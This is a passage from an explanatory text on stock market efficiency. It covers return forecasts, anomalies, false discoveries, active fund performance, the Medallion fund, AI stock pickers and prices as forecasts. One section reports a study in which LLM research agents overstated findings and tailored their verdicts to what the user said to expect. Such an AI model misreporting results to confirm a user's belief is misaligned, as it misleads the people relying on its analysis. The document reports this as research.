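John Campbell and Samuel Thompson, who had challenged early drafts by Welch and Goyal, showed that a forecast can be valuable even if its R² looks negligible. Take an investor who divides savings between shares and a safe asset by the earlier rule, $w = \mu/(\gamma\sigma^2)$. Let $S$ be the market's *Sharpe ratio*, its average return above the safe rate divided by the volatility of that return. Without a forecast, the investor keeps a constant fraction in shares and earns an average of $S^2/\gamma$ above the safe rate. With one, they hold more shares when the forecast is good and fewer when it is bad, and earn

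$$\frac{S^2 + R^2}{\gamma\,(1-R^2)}$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from the forecast:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}\cdot(1+S^2)$$

With a monthly R² of 0.5 per cent, a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.12 and $\gamma$ equal to 3, this is

$$\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{0.005}{0.995}\times 1.0144 \approx 0.0017$$

or 0.17 per cent a month, about 2 per cent a year. The investor's average return above the safe rate rises from 0.48 to 0.65 per cent a month, an increase of more than a third. An R² of 0.5 per cent seems trivial next to 100 per cent, but the relevant comparison is with the square of the Sharpe ratio, which here is only 1.44 per cent.

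Part of the gain is payment for extra risk. At a volatility of 4.62 per cent a month, the investor would normally keep 87 per cent of their savings in shares. A typical favourable forecast raises this to about 138 per cent, so the investor has to borrow, and a typical unfavourable one cuts it to 35 per cent. Given how the investor weighs risk against return, the added risk from these swings offsets half the gain, leaving the equivalent of a sure 1 per cent a year.

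Changing the holding also costs money. If the forecast changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.95 from one month to the next, the investor trades an average of about 13 per cent of their savings each month. If each month's forecast is unrelated to the last, the average is 58 per cent. Trading costs reduce the monthly gain of 0.17 per cent as follows, before any allowance for the extra risk.

| Cost per £100 traded | Gain from a slow forecast | Gain from a new forecast every month |
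|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| 10p | 0.16% | 0.11% |
| 30p | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| £1 | 0.04% | −0.41% |

An investor who took these costs into account would trade less and keep a little more of the gain, but would still need to know the variable's true effect. If they had only 20 years of data to estimate it, they could expect an R² of about 0.1 per cent. That is worth roughly 0.03 per cent a month before costs, or £3 a month to someone with £10,000.

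A real forecast with an R² of 0.5 per cent is therefore consistent with the claim that most savers cannot easily profit from predicting returns. It might be worth a great deal to a large fund with low trading costs, because 1 per cent a year on £1 billion is £10 million.

### Patterns among individual shares

Researchers have had more success predicting which shares will do better than others than predicting the whole market. They usually sort companies by some characteristic, buy the fifth expected to do best and sell short the fifth expected to do worst, so that the rises and falls of the market roughly cancel out. A pattern in returns that a standard model of risk does not explain is called an *anomaly*.

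Momentum is the most awkward anomaly for the efficient markets hypothesis because it predicts returns from past prices alone, and Fama called it a big embarrassment. A trader ranks shares by their returns over the past several months, buys the winners and sells the losers short. Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman described the pattern in 1993, and in 2001 they found that the strategy's returns had been higher since their first paper.

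Fama also accepts that slow reactions to earnings news are a problem for the hypothesis. Suppose investors expect a company to earn £1 a share and it reports £1.20. Its shares jump from £20 to £22 that day, then drift up to £22.40 over the next two months while the market stands still. Nothing new has happened in those months, so the price should have gone straight to £22.40. Someone who buys after the announcement earns 1.8 per cent, or about 0.8 per cent if buying and selling cost half a per cent each. The share might easily rise or fall by 10 per cent over the same two months for other reasons, so a trader would need to spread the bet over many companies to rely on that profit.

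McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined how 97 such predictors, from 80 studies, performed after researchers discovered them. They divided each predictor's history into the years covered by the original study's data, the gap between then and publication (56 months on average), and the years after publication, up to 2013.

| Period | Average monthly return | Fall from the original study |
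|---|---|---|
| Original study | 0.58% | |
| After the study's data end, before publication | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.26% | 58% |

The percentages come from comparing each predictor with its own earlier record, so they differ slightly from those calculated from the averages in the table. The 26 per cent fall is an upper limit on how much of the original return was luck, because some traders read drafts before publication and may already have been reducing the pattern. The fall after publication is 32 points larger, and McLean and Pontiff attribute the difference to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it. As evidence, they found that after publication, trading in the relevant shares increased and short sellers moved towards those with low predicted returns.

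So the average predictor's return fell by more than half but did not disappear. Returns fell less where the shares were hard to trade and individually volatile, as the cost-adjusted claim implies. They fell more for predictors that use only prices and trading volumes. Momentum is one of these, but its returns rose in the first years after publication.

Trading costs can easily cancel out an average return of 0.26 per cent a month. Suppose a strategy owns £100 of shares, has sold another £100 short, and replaces a third of each every month. It must trade about £133 a month. At 20p per £100 traded, that costs 0.27 per cent a month, slightly more than the strategy earns. A strategy that replaces a third of its shares once a year pays only about 0.02 per cent a month. Costs therefore reduce the return from fast patterns such as momentum more than the return from slow ones such as the high returns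 of value stocks.

Professionals can improve their odds by combining patterns. The returns of McLean and Pontiff's 97 portfolios had an average correlation of only 0.03. If the portfolios were equally volatile, holding them together would carry about four-fifths less risk than holding just one, without lowering the average return. An investor who followed only one would have to wait a long time to learn whether it still worked.

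### The dispute over replication

Researchers disagree about how many anomalies were ever real. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang reported in 2020 that 65 per cent of 452 anomalies failed the usual statistical test when they retested them with less weight on tiny companies. The failure rate rose to 82 per cent under a stricter test that allowed for how many patterns had been tried. But Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen concluded in 2023 that more than 80 per cent of the patterns the original studies had found significant did replicate.

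Much of the difference comes from what counts as a replication. The smallest 60 per cent or so of American listed companies make up only about 3 per cent of the market's value. Suppose a pattern earns 1 per cent a month among them and 0.1 per cent among the rest. If every company has equal weight, as in nearly all of McLean and Pontiff's portfolios, the pattern earns 0.64 per cent a month. If companies are weighted by value, it earns 0.13 per cent, which a statistical test could easily miss. A researcher asking whether the pattern exists may prefer the first figure, but a pension fund investing £1 billion needs the second.

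Jensen and colleagues also judged each pattern partly by the evidence from similar patterns and from other countries. If portfolios based on five related measures of cheapness all earn modest returns, the results support one another, even if each would narrowly fail a test on its own. This is reasonable if the measures reflect a common cause, but too generous if researchers found all five by searching the same data, where they had done well by chance. Results from other countries make that less likely.

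Neither count shows how many patterns a trader could use today, because a pattern can replicate in the original data and still have lost most of its return since publication.

### False discoveries

Researchers who try many variables will find some that seem to predict returns even if none do. A test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm for one useless variable in 20. Someone who tries 20 unrelated useless variables has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and with 100 the chance is over 99 per cent. Fama warned in 1991 that clever researchers "rummaging for forecasting variables" were sure to find patterns that looked reliable but were spurious.

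False discoveries can outnumber real ones. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible patterns, of which 50 are real. If their test detects 60 per cent of the real patterns and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the others, they would find about 30 real patterns and 48 false ones. If they publish only their successes, readers will see nearly 80 significant results and cannot tell that more than half are false.

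A standard remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the number of attempts rises. Under Sture Holm's method, a researcher who tests nine variables at the 5 per cent level accepts the best of them only if chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 0.56 per cent of the time (5 per cent divided by nine). But this works only if the researcher counts every attempt, including those abandoned halfway. Of the 46 market predictors that Goyal and colleagues tested, two or three could be expected to pass a single 5 per cent test by luck. The predictors that survived passed both an in-sample and an out-of-sample test, which is harder, but the two tests used some of the same data.

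Research agents built on large language models can now carry out the whole search for predictors, from choosing variables to writing the code and judging the results. In November 2026, *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) tested four of them on simulated data with known right answers. Each sample had 700 months of returns and eight possible predictors. The agents had to build a forecast and report whether it would beat the historical average over the following 360 months. In 110 of the samples, none of the predictors had any effect.

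Liu compared the agents with a conventional regression test that used Holm's correction. He later added one sentence to the instructions for three of the agents, telling them to announce success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5 per cent level, taking into account everything they had tried.

| | False alarms | Real predictors detected | False alarms with the 5% rule | Real predictors detected with the 5% rule |
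|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 3% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | not tested | not tested |
| Conventional test | 8% | 56% | | |

The detection rates are for samples in which one predictor had a true R² of 1 per cent. Opus and Terra found more of these predictors than the conventional test did, but mostly because they accepted weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the conventional test until it gave as many false alarms as each agent, none of the three commercial models had a clear advantage over it, and Qwen did much worse. The comparison somewhat favoured the conventional test, because the simulated predictors had simple linear effects, which the test is designed to detect. Agents that can construct more complicated forecasts might do better on real markets.

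The agents' conclusions also depended heavily on what Liu told them to expect. In a separate experiment, Terra reported success in 34 per cent of samples when told that timing the market was very unlikely to work, and in 87 per cent of the same samples when told that earlier research had found a genuine signal. Someone who believes in a pattern and asks an agent to check it could easily have that belief confirmed, whether or not it is true.

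Liu suggests letting the agent search for a forecast, then applying a test fixed in advance to data the agent has never seen. When he tried this, false alarms fell to 5 per cent or less, but the test detected only 25 to 28 per cent of the real predictors that the commercial agents had looked for. Trusting the agents' own verdicts also lost most of the signal. A forecaster who used a commercial agent's model whenever the agent reported success, and the historical average otherwise, would have had an average out-of-sample R² of 0.16 to 0.17 per cent in samples where the true figure was 1 per cent. By the formula above, that is worth less than 0.06 per cent a month before costs, compared with 0.34 per cent for someone who knew the true relationship.

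## Who does better than the market

Some investors might still profit from forecasts as weak as these, or from research that academics never see. Most professional fund managers trail the market, but that doesn't rule out such profits. William Sharpe showed in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991) that the average manager would trail the market even if prices were badly wrong.

### Sharpe's arithmetic

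Suppose all the shares in a market are worth £100 billion and return 10 per cent in a year, or £10 billion. Index funds own £40 billion of them in the same proportions as the market, so they earn 10 per cent, or £4 billion. Everybody else holds some other mix, and Sharpe calls them *active* investors. They must have earned the remaining £6 billion on their £60 billion, which is also 10 per cent. If active management costs 1 per cent a year and an index fund costs 0.1 per cent, the average actively managed pound earns 9 per cent after costs and the average indexed pound earns 9.9 per cent.

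This calculation holds whether or not prices are right. Whenever an active investor sold Palm at 95 dollars, somebody else bought it, and that buyer was almost always another active investor. The seller's gain relative to the market was the buyer's loss. Even if prices were random, the average actively managed pound would earn the market return before costs. The poor average results of active investors therefore can't show that markets are efficient. They do support the advice to buy index funds, because a saver who can't tell good managers from bad should expect roughly the average.

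Sharpe's result covers all active investors together, and fund managers are only some of them. Professional funds could beat the market as a group if private investors lost to them. They usually don't, which is mild evidence that private investors' mistakes are hard to exploit, at least by enough to cover a fund's costs.

The arithmetic also assumes that index funds never have to trade. Lasse Pedersen objected in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (2018) that the shares that make up the market keep changing. When a company issues new shares or joins an index, index funds have to buy, and active investors can sell to them at a profit. That could let active investors as a group earn slightly more than the market before costs.

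### How many funds fall behind

In 2025, 79 per cent of actively managed American large-company funds returned less than the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest American companies. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, put the figure at 67 per cent for the first half of 2026. Only 38 per cent of emerging-market funds trailed their benchmark in those six months.

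These counts measure returns after fees, and they include funds that later closed. Leaving those funds out would make managers' results look better than they were, because funds with poor records close more often. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the counts, earns licence fees from index funds and so has an interest in the result. But the research firm Morningstar reaches similar conclusions by a different method.

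Morningstar compares each active fund with the average pound or dollar in index funds of the same type, after their fees. This is a fairer comparison for savers, who can't buy an index without paying something. A fund that closes during the period counts as a failure. By this standard, Morningstar (2026) found that just over 40 per cent of active funds succeeded in the year to June 2026. The ten-year figure was 25 per cent, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026), which also gives these success rates by type of fund:

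| Type of fund | Year to June 2026 | Ten years to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US large companies, growth | 17% | 5% |
| US large companies, mixed | 32% | 11% |
| US large companies, value | 32% | 26% |
| Emerging markets | 70% | 37% |
| Bonds | 52% | 45% |
| Global property | 74% | 45% |

Emerging-market funds did very well in the latest year, but most failed over ten years. Cheaper active funds succeeded more often, with a ten-year success rate of 33 per cent for the cheapest fifth and 20 per cent for the most expensive fifth.

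Fees don't explain all the failures, though. Pension funds and other large investors usually hire managers through separate accounts with lower fees. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty's *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard* compares these accounts with ordinary mutual funds over the ten years to the end of 2025.

| Share that trailed the benchmark over ten years | Before fees | After fees |
|---|---|---|
| Share funds for the public | 71% | 87% |
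| Institutional share accounts | 72% | 80% |
| Bond funds for the public | 38% | 73% |
| Institutional bond accounts | 42% | 50% |

Nearly half of the public bond funds that trailed the market did so because of their fees. Among share portfolios, more than 70 per cent of public funds and more than 70 per cent of institutional accounts trailed even before fees. Managers of institutional accounts report their own results, so the true figures for those accounts may be worse.

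Sharpe's average active investor matches the market, but 71 per cent of funds can still trail it before fees. Trading costs account for some of the gap, since they reduce returns even before a manager charges a fee. Most funds can also trail when a few big winners raise the average. Suppose a market has ten equally large companies, and one share doubles while the other nine stand still. The market returns 10 per cent. If ten managers each own a different share, their average return is also 10 per cent, yet nine of them trail the market. When a few very successful companies produce most of the gains, as they have in America in recent years, most managers can fall behind without being worse than average at choosing shares.

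### What the benchmark leaves out

A fund can beat its benchmark in a given year because of what it owns outside the benchmark. In the first half of 2026, the S&P 500 returned 10 per cent and the corresponding index of small companies returned 24 per cent. A large-company fund with 15 per cent of its money in an ordinary selection of small companies would have earned

$$0.85 \times 10\% + 0.15 \times 24\% = 12.1\%$$

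and beaten its benchmark by 2.1 percentage points without choosing a single share well. A small-company fund with 15 per cent in large companies would have trailed its own benchmark by the same amount. In the same six months, 69 per cent of small-company funds trailed, compared with 41 per cent over the whole of 2025, when large companies had done better.

Ganti and colleagues suggest that such holdings also helped funds that invest in small companies outside America. Those funds' benchmark rose by only 6 per cent, 4 points less than the index for all companies in those countries, and just 35 per cent of the funds trailed it. This explanation doesn't work as well for emerging-market funds, because their benchmark rose by 22 per cent, far more than shares in rich countries, so holdings in rich countries would have lowered their returns. The emerging-market funds may have chosen well, or many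 of them may have made the same lucky bet on a country or industry, and six months of results are too little evidence to tell which.

Short-term results mislead in other ways too. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2025* (2025) reported that 54 per cent of large-company funds were trailing the market at mid-year, and that the industry was on track for its best year since 2022. By December, 79 per cent were trailing, the fourth-worst result in 25 years.

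Over longer periods, a fund can also beat a broad index by favouring value or momentum stocks. An investor could have bought that exposure more cheaply, or might regard the extra return as payment for risk. As Franzoni notes, Mark Carhart found in 1997 that mutual funds' apparent outperformance disappeared once he allowed for momentum. This is the joint-hypothesis problem again, since how much skill a researcher finds depends on what they count as a normal return.

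### Luck and skill

If 1,000 managers have no skill and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 will beat it five years in a row (1,000 ÷ 2⁵), and about one will beat it ten years in a row. Each of the 31 will have an impressive record and probably a convincing explanation for it.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 managers do have skill, and that each of them beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the yearly differences follow a bell curve, a skilled manager has a 69 per cent chance of winning in any one year and a 16 per cent chance of winning five years in a row. So about 16 skilled managers and 28 lucky ones will have perfect five-year records. A saver who picks one of these winners at random is still more likely to get a lucky manager than a skilled one.

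A longer record helps, but slowly. After $T$ years, the expected t-statistic is

$$t = \frac{\text{yearly edge}}{\text{yearly volatility of the edge}} \times \sqrt{T}$$

With a ratio of one half, it takes 16 years on average to reach 2, and even then about half of these skilled managers will be below 2 because of bad luck. A ratio of one quarter would still be worth having, but it takes 64 years to reach 2, and most managers don't work long enough to prove that they are skilled.

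Researchers can learn more from thousands of funds together than from any one of them. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010), Eugene Fama and Kenneth French studied American share funds from 1984 to 2006. The funds as a group earned about the market return before costs and roughly 1 per cent a year less after them, much as Sharpe's arithmetic implies. Fama and French then simulated returns for funds without skill. They subtracted each fund's average abnormal return from its record, drew months at random from what was left, and measured how good the best funds looked. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared the simulated results with the real ones.

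After costs, most real funds did worse than funds in the imaginary world, and only the very best did about as well as the luckiest there. Before costs, the real results were more spread out than luck alone would produce, so some managers had skill and others lost money through bad choices. Fama and French estimated that about one manager in six had enough skill to add more than 1.25 per cent a year before costs. Some of these managers could cover their costs, but their records are hard to tell apart from those of lucky managers who could not.

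Other researchers see more skill. Franzoni lists several studies in which some managers persistently beat the market. One of them, from 2006 by Robert Kosowski and colleagues, used a similar simulation but drew random months separately for each fund, whereas Fama and French drew the same months for all funds at once. Fama and French's method seems better, because funds that own similar shares tend to be lucky or unlucky together, and treating them as independent makes extreme results look less likely to occur by chance.

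Managers with real skill should keep winning, so another way to look for skill is to track past winners. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, tracked the 334 large-company funds whose returns were in the top half in 2021. Only 15 of them (4.5 per cent) stayed in the top half in each of the next four years, fewer than the 21 or so (6.25 per cent) expected by chance. None of the 164 funds in the top quarter stayed there throughout, which isn't surprising, since fewer than one would be expected to do so by chance.

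Over three years, by contrast, 49 per cent of the large-company funds in the top half in 2023 stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, about twice the 25 per cent expected by chance. But the previous edition, *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* by Di Gioia, Ganti and Malinowski, gave a figure of 9 per cent for the three years from 2022. The difference is more likely to come from funds with the same style winning and losing together than from managers becoming five times as consistent in a year. Funds that owned a lot of the giant technology companies did badly in 2022 and then well for several years.

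These swings in style can make past results misleading. Of the large-company funds in the bottom quarter over the three years to 2022, 49 per cent were in the top quarter over the next three. Only 6 per cent of those in the top quarter stayed there. Persistence figures from a few years are therefore weak evidence about skill, whether they are above or below chance.

### Where a skilled manager's profits go

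Even if savers could identify a skilled manager, they might not earn anything extra. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green explained why in a 2004 model that Franzoni summarises. Investors have plenty of money but few skilled managers to give it to, so they send more to managers who seem good. But managers have only so many good ideas, and their larger trades push prices against them.

Suppose a manager charges a 1 per cent fee and can beat the market by 3 per cent a year with £100 million, by 2 per cent with £200 million and by 1 per cent with £300 million. While the fund has £100 million, clients earn 2 per cent more than the index after the fee, so others join. As the fund grows, the manager does best by investing £200 million actively, which earns £4 million a year more than the index, and putting the rest into the index. Investors keep joining until the fund reaches £400 million, when the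 extra £4 million is 1 per cent of the fund and just covers the fee. Clients then earn the same as they would from the index, and the manager's income has risen from £1 million to £4 million a year.

The clients' returns alone would suggest that this manager had no skill. Berk and Jules van Binsbergen therefore measured skill by the money a fund makes before fees, instead of its percentage return. In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015), they estimated that the average fund made about $3.2 million a year more than comparable index funds, and that differences between managers lasted for up to ten years. If they are right, other investors must have lost what the funds gained.

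The model also explains why good results often don't last. Investors can't distinguish skill from luck very well, so a lucky manager attracts more money than they can invest profitably, and the fund then does worse. Savers who choose last year's best funds therefore invest after the advantage has gone.

But if investors always moved their money sensibly, their returns after fees would match the index's. Fama and French found that they were about 1 per cent a year lower. Some savers evidently stay with managers who aren't worth their fees. Bad funds do disappear eventually. By the end of 2025, 23 per cent of the American share funds in the bottom quarter over the five years to 2020 had closed or merged, compared with 10 per cent of those in the top quarter.

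Large investors may do a little better. Franzoni cites evidence that they earn more from active managers than small investors do, and that the versions of funds sold to institutions outperform. This fits the theory of Gârleanu and Pedersen, in which investors who can afford to search for a good manager have to earn something in return for the search.

### Medallion

The strongest counterexample is the Medallion fund, run by Renaissance Technologies, the mathematician Jim Simons's firm. Renaissance hires scientists to find small, short-lived patterns in prices and trades on them by computer. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Gregory Zuckerman reports that Medallion returned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and 39 per cent after them. The fees were among the highest in the industry, rising to 5 per cent of the money invested plus 44 per cent of the profits.

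Bradford Cornell's *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (2020) examines 31 years of the fund's returns. Before fees, the fund made money every year, including during the dot-com crash and the financial crisis. It tended to do better when the market did worse, so its returns can't be compensation for ordinary market risk. Its yearly Sharpe ratio was about 2, which gives a t-statistic of roughly 2 × √31, or 11. Even the best of a million unskilled funds could not plausibly reach that by luck.

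Medallion's record is hard to reconcile with even the cost-adjusted claim, because the fund earned far more than its scientists and computers cost. A defender could count all the profit as the price of hiring the few people who can earn such returns, but then no amount of profit could refute the claim.

The claim that investors cannot easily beat the market still holds because almost nobody can invest in Medallion. Renaissance closed the fund to new outside investors in 1993 and had returned the remaining outsiders' money by about 2005, leaving only the firm's own people invested. It has also held the fund to around 10 billion dollars by paying out profits. Ten billion dollars growing at 39 per cent a year would become about 270 billion after ten years and more than 7 trillion after twenty. The patterns Medallion trades on could not have supported anything like that amount.

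Berk and Green's model explains the closure well. A fund that stays open attracts new money until its clients no longer have an advantage, but Renaissance's employees could supply all the money the strategy needed and keep the profit. Outsiders can still invest in the firm's other funds, which trade more slowly and hold much more money. In 2020, according to press reports, Medallion gained about 76 per cent while the largest of these funds lost about a fifth, so investors could correctly identify a highly skilled firm and still lose money with it.

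### AI stock pickers

AI systems can read far more news and company reports than a human analyst, at very little cost. In January 2026, *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) reported that one had beaten the market by a wide margin. Chen and Pu asked a leading American AI model to rate about 1,000 large American companies every trading night from April 2025. The model searched the web itself and scored each share from −5 to +5. Chen and Pu then calculated the return from buying the 20 highest-rated shares at the next morning's opening price, with more money in the larger companies, and holding them until the following morning.

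This portfolio gained about 50 per cent in nine months, while an index of the same 1,000 companies gained about 26 per cent. After allowing for six standard sources of return, including value and momentum, Chen and Pu estimate the abnormal return at 0.184 per cent a day, or about 46 per cent a year, with a t-statistic of 2.46. They report a Sharpe ratio of 2.43, in the same range as Medallion's. The paper is an early draft, and its main tables have different figures, 0.334 per cent a day and a Sharpe ratio of 3.23.

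The model's low ratings were much less useful than its high ones, as the 20 lowest-rated shares did not do reliably worse than the market. Chen and Pu suggest that this is because good news is usually clear, while companies disguise bad news and enthusiasts on social media tell one another to buy after a share's price falls.

An important strength of Chen and Pu's test is that they collected every rating before anyone knew the next day's prices. Tests on past data are unreliable because an AI model may remember what happened to share prices in the years covered by its training data. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked one model, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a correlation of 0.69 with the true ranking. For periods after its training ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could have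 been chance.

Trading costs don't explain the result either, as long as the trades are small. The strategy replaced 57 per cent of its shares each day, so it traded about £115 a day for every £100 invested. An abnormal return of 0.184 per cent would cover costs of up to 16p per £100 traded. For companies this large, the gap between buying and selling prices is about 2p per £100.

The main weakness is that the test covered only 158 trading days. Taken at face value, the figure of 0.184 per cent and its t-statistic are consistent with a true abnormal return of anything from 9 to 83 per cent a year. The model gave its highest average ratings to Broadcom, Nvidia and Microsoft, at a time when investors were very enthusiastic about AI companies. The six standard sources of return include a general preference for growth stocks but nothing specific to AI, so some of the apparent skill may have been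 a successful bet on one industry.

Wang ran a broader test and found no evidence of skill. Six AI models traded shares in 56 large American companies through most of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant abnormal return. In the median run, 78 per cent of the return came from holding shares in general or shares of a certain style. The models' choices ranked on average at the 54th percentile when compared with random shares from the same industry on the same day, while chance would put them at the 50th. Two runs of the same model under the same conditions differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points, so a single good result is weak evidence of skill.

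Wang also showed how easily a test can create a false edge, using a simple rule of buying shares after good headlines and selling them short after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32 per cent a trade when the test assumed that each headline was known by the close of trading that day. But companies publish much of their news after the close. When the test delayed each trade until the morning after the headline, the rule lost 0.07 per cent a trade.

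Wang's test does not refute Chen and Pu, who timed their trades properly and tested something different. Wang's models could not search the web, saw at most three headlines for each company, and traded once a week. They were small and medium-sized models, not the strongest available. The test is better evidence against trading systems ordinary people can easily set up than against the best possible AI analyst.

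Other results vary widely. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes an experiment with Chinese shares from the start of 2024 to April 2026. One model gained 85 per cent and another lost 24 per cent, while the market gained 37 per cent. The first model's result would look very impressive on its own.

No existing record of live trading settles the question. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on thousands of AI agents that traded cryptocurrencies for their users during parts of a six-month period. In a three-week contest with real money and high fees, 16 per cent of the accounts made a profit. In a second group, which mostly traded with imaginary money at live prices, agents made money on 41 per cent of their trades, compared with 50 per cent for a sample of human traders. Barton and colleagues found no sign in either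 group that the agents could predict prices, but cryptocurrencies differ from shares, and the users chose many of the agents' settings.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more successful trading account, which gained 34.5 per cent between March and August 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4 per cent. The account traded with imaginary money and had a larger fall along the way than the index fund. It combined AI analysts with a momentum strategy and fixed rules that took over when the AI was unavailable, so the AI may have contributed little to the gain.

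None of these records covers a full year of live trading in shares. An edge as strong as the one Chen and Pu report would become clear within a few years if it lasted, but an edge half as large as its volatility would take 16 years.

### Whether an AI edge would survive wide use

Suppose the AI finds news overnight that makes a share worth £100.18, and the share would otherwise open at £100. One user with £10,000 can buy at £100 and earn 18p a share. If thousands of users ask the same model and all try to buy at the opening, the price opens near £100.18. None of them gains, even though the AI's analysis is sound, because the price already reflects it.

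Some profit would have to remain, because research would still cost something. A £240-a-year subscription would take 2.4 per cent of £10,000 in savings, but only 0.0024 per cent of a £10 million fund. Large funds would therefore keep trading until the edge was far too small to cover a saver's subscription. Cheap AI research should make prices more accurate without making ordinary investors better able to beat the market.

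*Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* raises a similar problem with testing such systems, because prices adjust as investors adopt AI and the patterns the AI learned may fade. Published anomalies have lost more than half their returns, and an AI strategy that anyone can copy by typing a question could fade much faster.

Wide use of AI models might also create new pricing errors. Texas McCombs' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* warns that if many funds rely on the same two or three models, they will tend to buy the same shares. They could then push prices too high, and all try to sell at once when the models' forecasts changed. A trader who bet against them might profit, but would face the usual risk of betting too early.

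An AI trading system is most likely to keep beating the market if its owner keeps it secret and limits how much money it manages, as Renaissance did with Medallion. A firm with such a system would have little reason to publish its results or sell access. Public tests may miss the most profitable systems for this reason, but ordinary savers can't invest in them.

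## Reading a market price as a forecast

People who can't beat the market may still want to learn from its prices. Even in a perfectly efficient market, however, a price can differ from the best forecast, because people pay more for money that arrives when they need it most. Newspapers often report prices as forecasts when traders bet on next year's oil price, the next interest-rate decision or the winner of the next election.

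### A recession contract at 30 cents

Suppose a contract pays 1 dollar if there is a recession next year and nothing if there isn't, and it costs 30 cents. Ignore interest. A contract that pays 1 dollar if there is no recession must cost 70 cents, because anyone who buys both is sure of a dollar. If a dollar were equally useful either way, the chance of a recession would be 30 per cent. But people lose jobs and savings in a recession, so suppose investors value a dollar 1.5 times as much then. If $p$ is the probability of a recession, the two prices must satisfy

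$$\frac{1.5\,p}{1-p} = \frac{0.30}{0.70}$$

which gives $p = 2/9$, or about 22 per cent. With the same factor, a price of 10 cents means a probability of 7 per cent, and a price of 50 cents means 40 per cent.

Buyers pay 30 cents for a contract that returns 22 cents on average, which is as reasonable as insuring a house. Sellers keep the other 8 cents, on average, as a premium for the risk of losing money at the worst time. An efficient price therefore satisfies the martingale condition only after adjusting for this premium. Economists call the 30 per cent implied by the price a *risk-neutral probability*. Noguer i Alonso describes such probabilities as tools for pricing, not literal descriptions of the world.

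The factor of 1.5 is hard to estimate. Under a standard formula, with the same risk aversion of 3 as in earlier examples, it corresponds to investors whose spending falls by about 13 per cent in a recession. If their spending falls by only 2 per cent, the factor is 1.06 and the probability is 29 per cent. The contract's own record would be slow to help. If the true chance is 22 per cent, it would take more than a century of yearly contracts to show convincingly that it isn't 30. A contract on who wins an Oscar needs no such correction, since hardly anyone's wealth depends on the result.

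Disagreement among traders can also separate the price from the average opinion. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a result by the economist Charles Manski about traders who don't mind risk and put all their money on whichever side looks cheap. If they have equal budgets and the price is 30 cents, the bets match up only when 30 per cent of the traders back a recession and 70 per cent bet against it. If the first group is certain of a recession and the second thinks the chance is just under 30 per cent, the average belief is about 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 30, or 51 per cent. If the first group thinks the chance is just over 30 per cent and the second thinks a recession is impossible, the average is about 9 per cent. Real traders are more cautious. In a model where traders have a particular kind of risk aversion (logarithmic utility) and their opinions are spread symmetrically,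 the price equals the average belief.

### Exchange rates, oil and interest rates

Currency traders can agree today on the exchange rate for a trade a year from now. Interest rates determine this *forward rate*. If dollars earn 5 per cent and yen earn 1 per cent, the forward price of the yen must be about 4 per cent above today's price, or traders could make a riskless profit by borrowing one currency and lending the other. The 4 per cent is not necessarily a forecast that the yen will rise, because investors may want a premium for holding one of the currencies. *Long-Horizon Exchange Rate Expectations* (Kremens, Martin and Varela, 2025) cites a large literature showing that currencies with high interest rates have earned higher returns on average.

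A forecast that the exchange rate won't change is hard to beat. In *Exchange rate models of the seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested the leading economic models and the forward rate over periods of one to twelve months. Their companion chapter, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), reports that the no-change forecast did as well as any of the estimated models. The models failed to beat it even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual later values of variables such as the money supply, which no real forecaster would have had.

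Forty years of further attempts have produced only small improvements. Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, collected 8,413 published forecast errors and found that the models' typical error was on average 4 per cent larger than the no-change forecast's. Simple models based on purchasing power, which assume that a currency will eventually rise if goods are unusually cheap in its country, did beat the no-change forecast. Complicated models tended to do worse, and models in general did better over longer periods.

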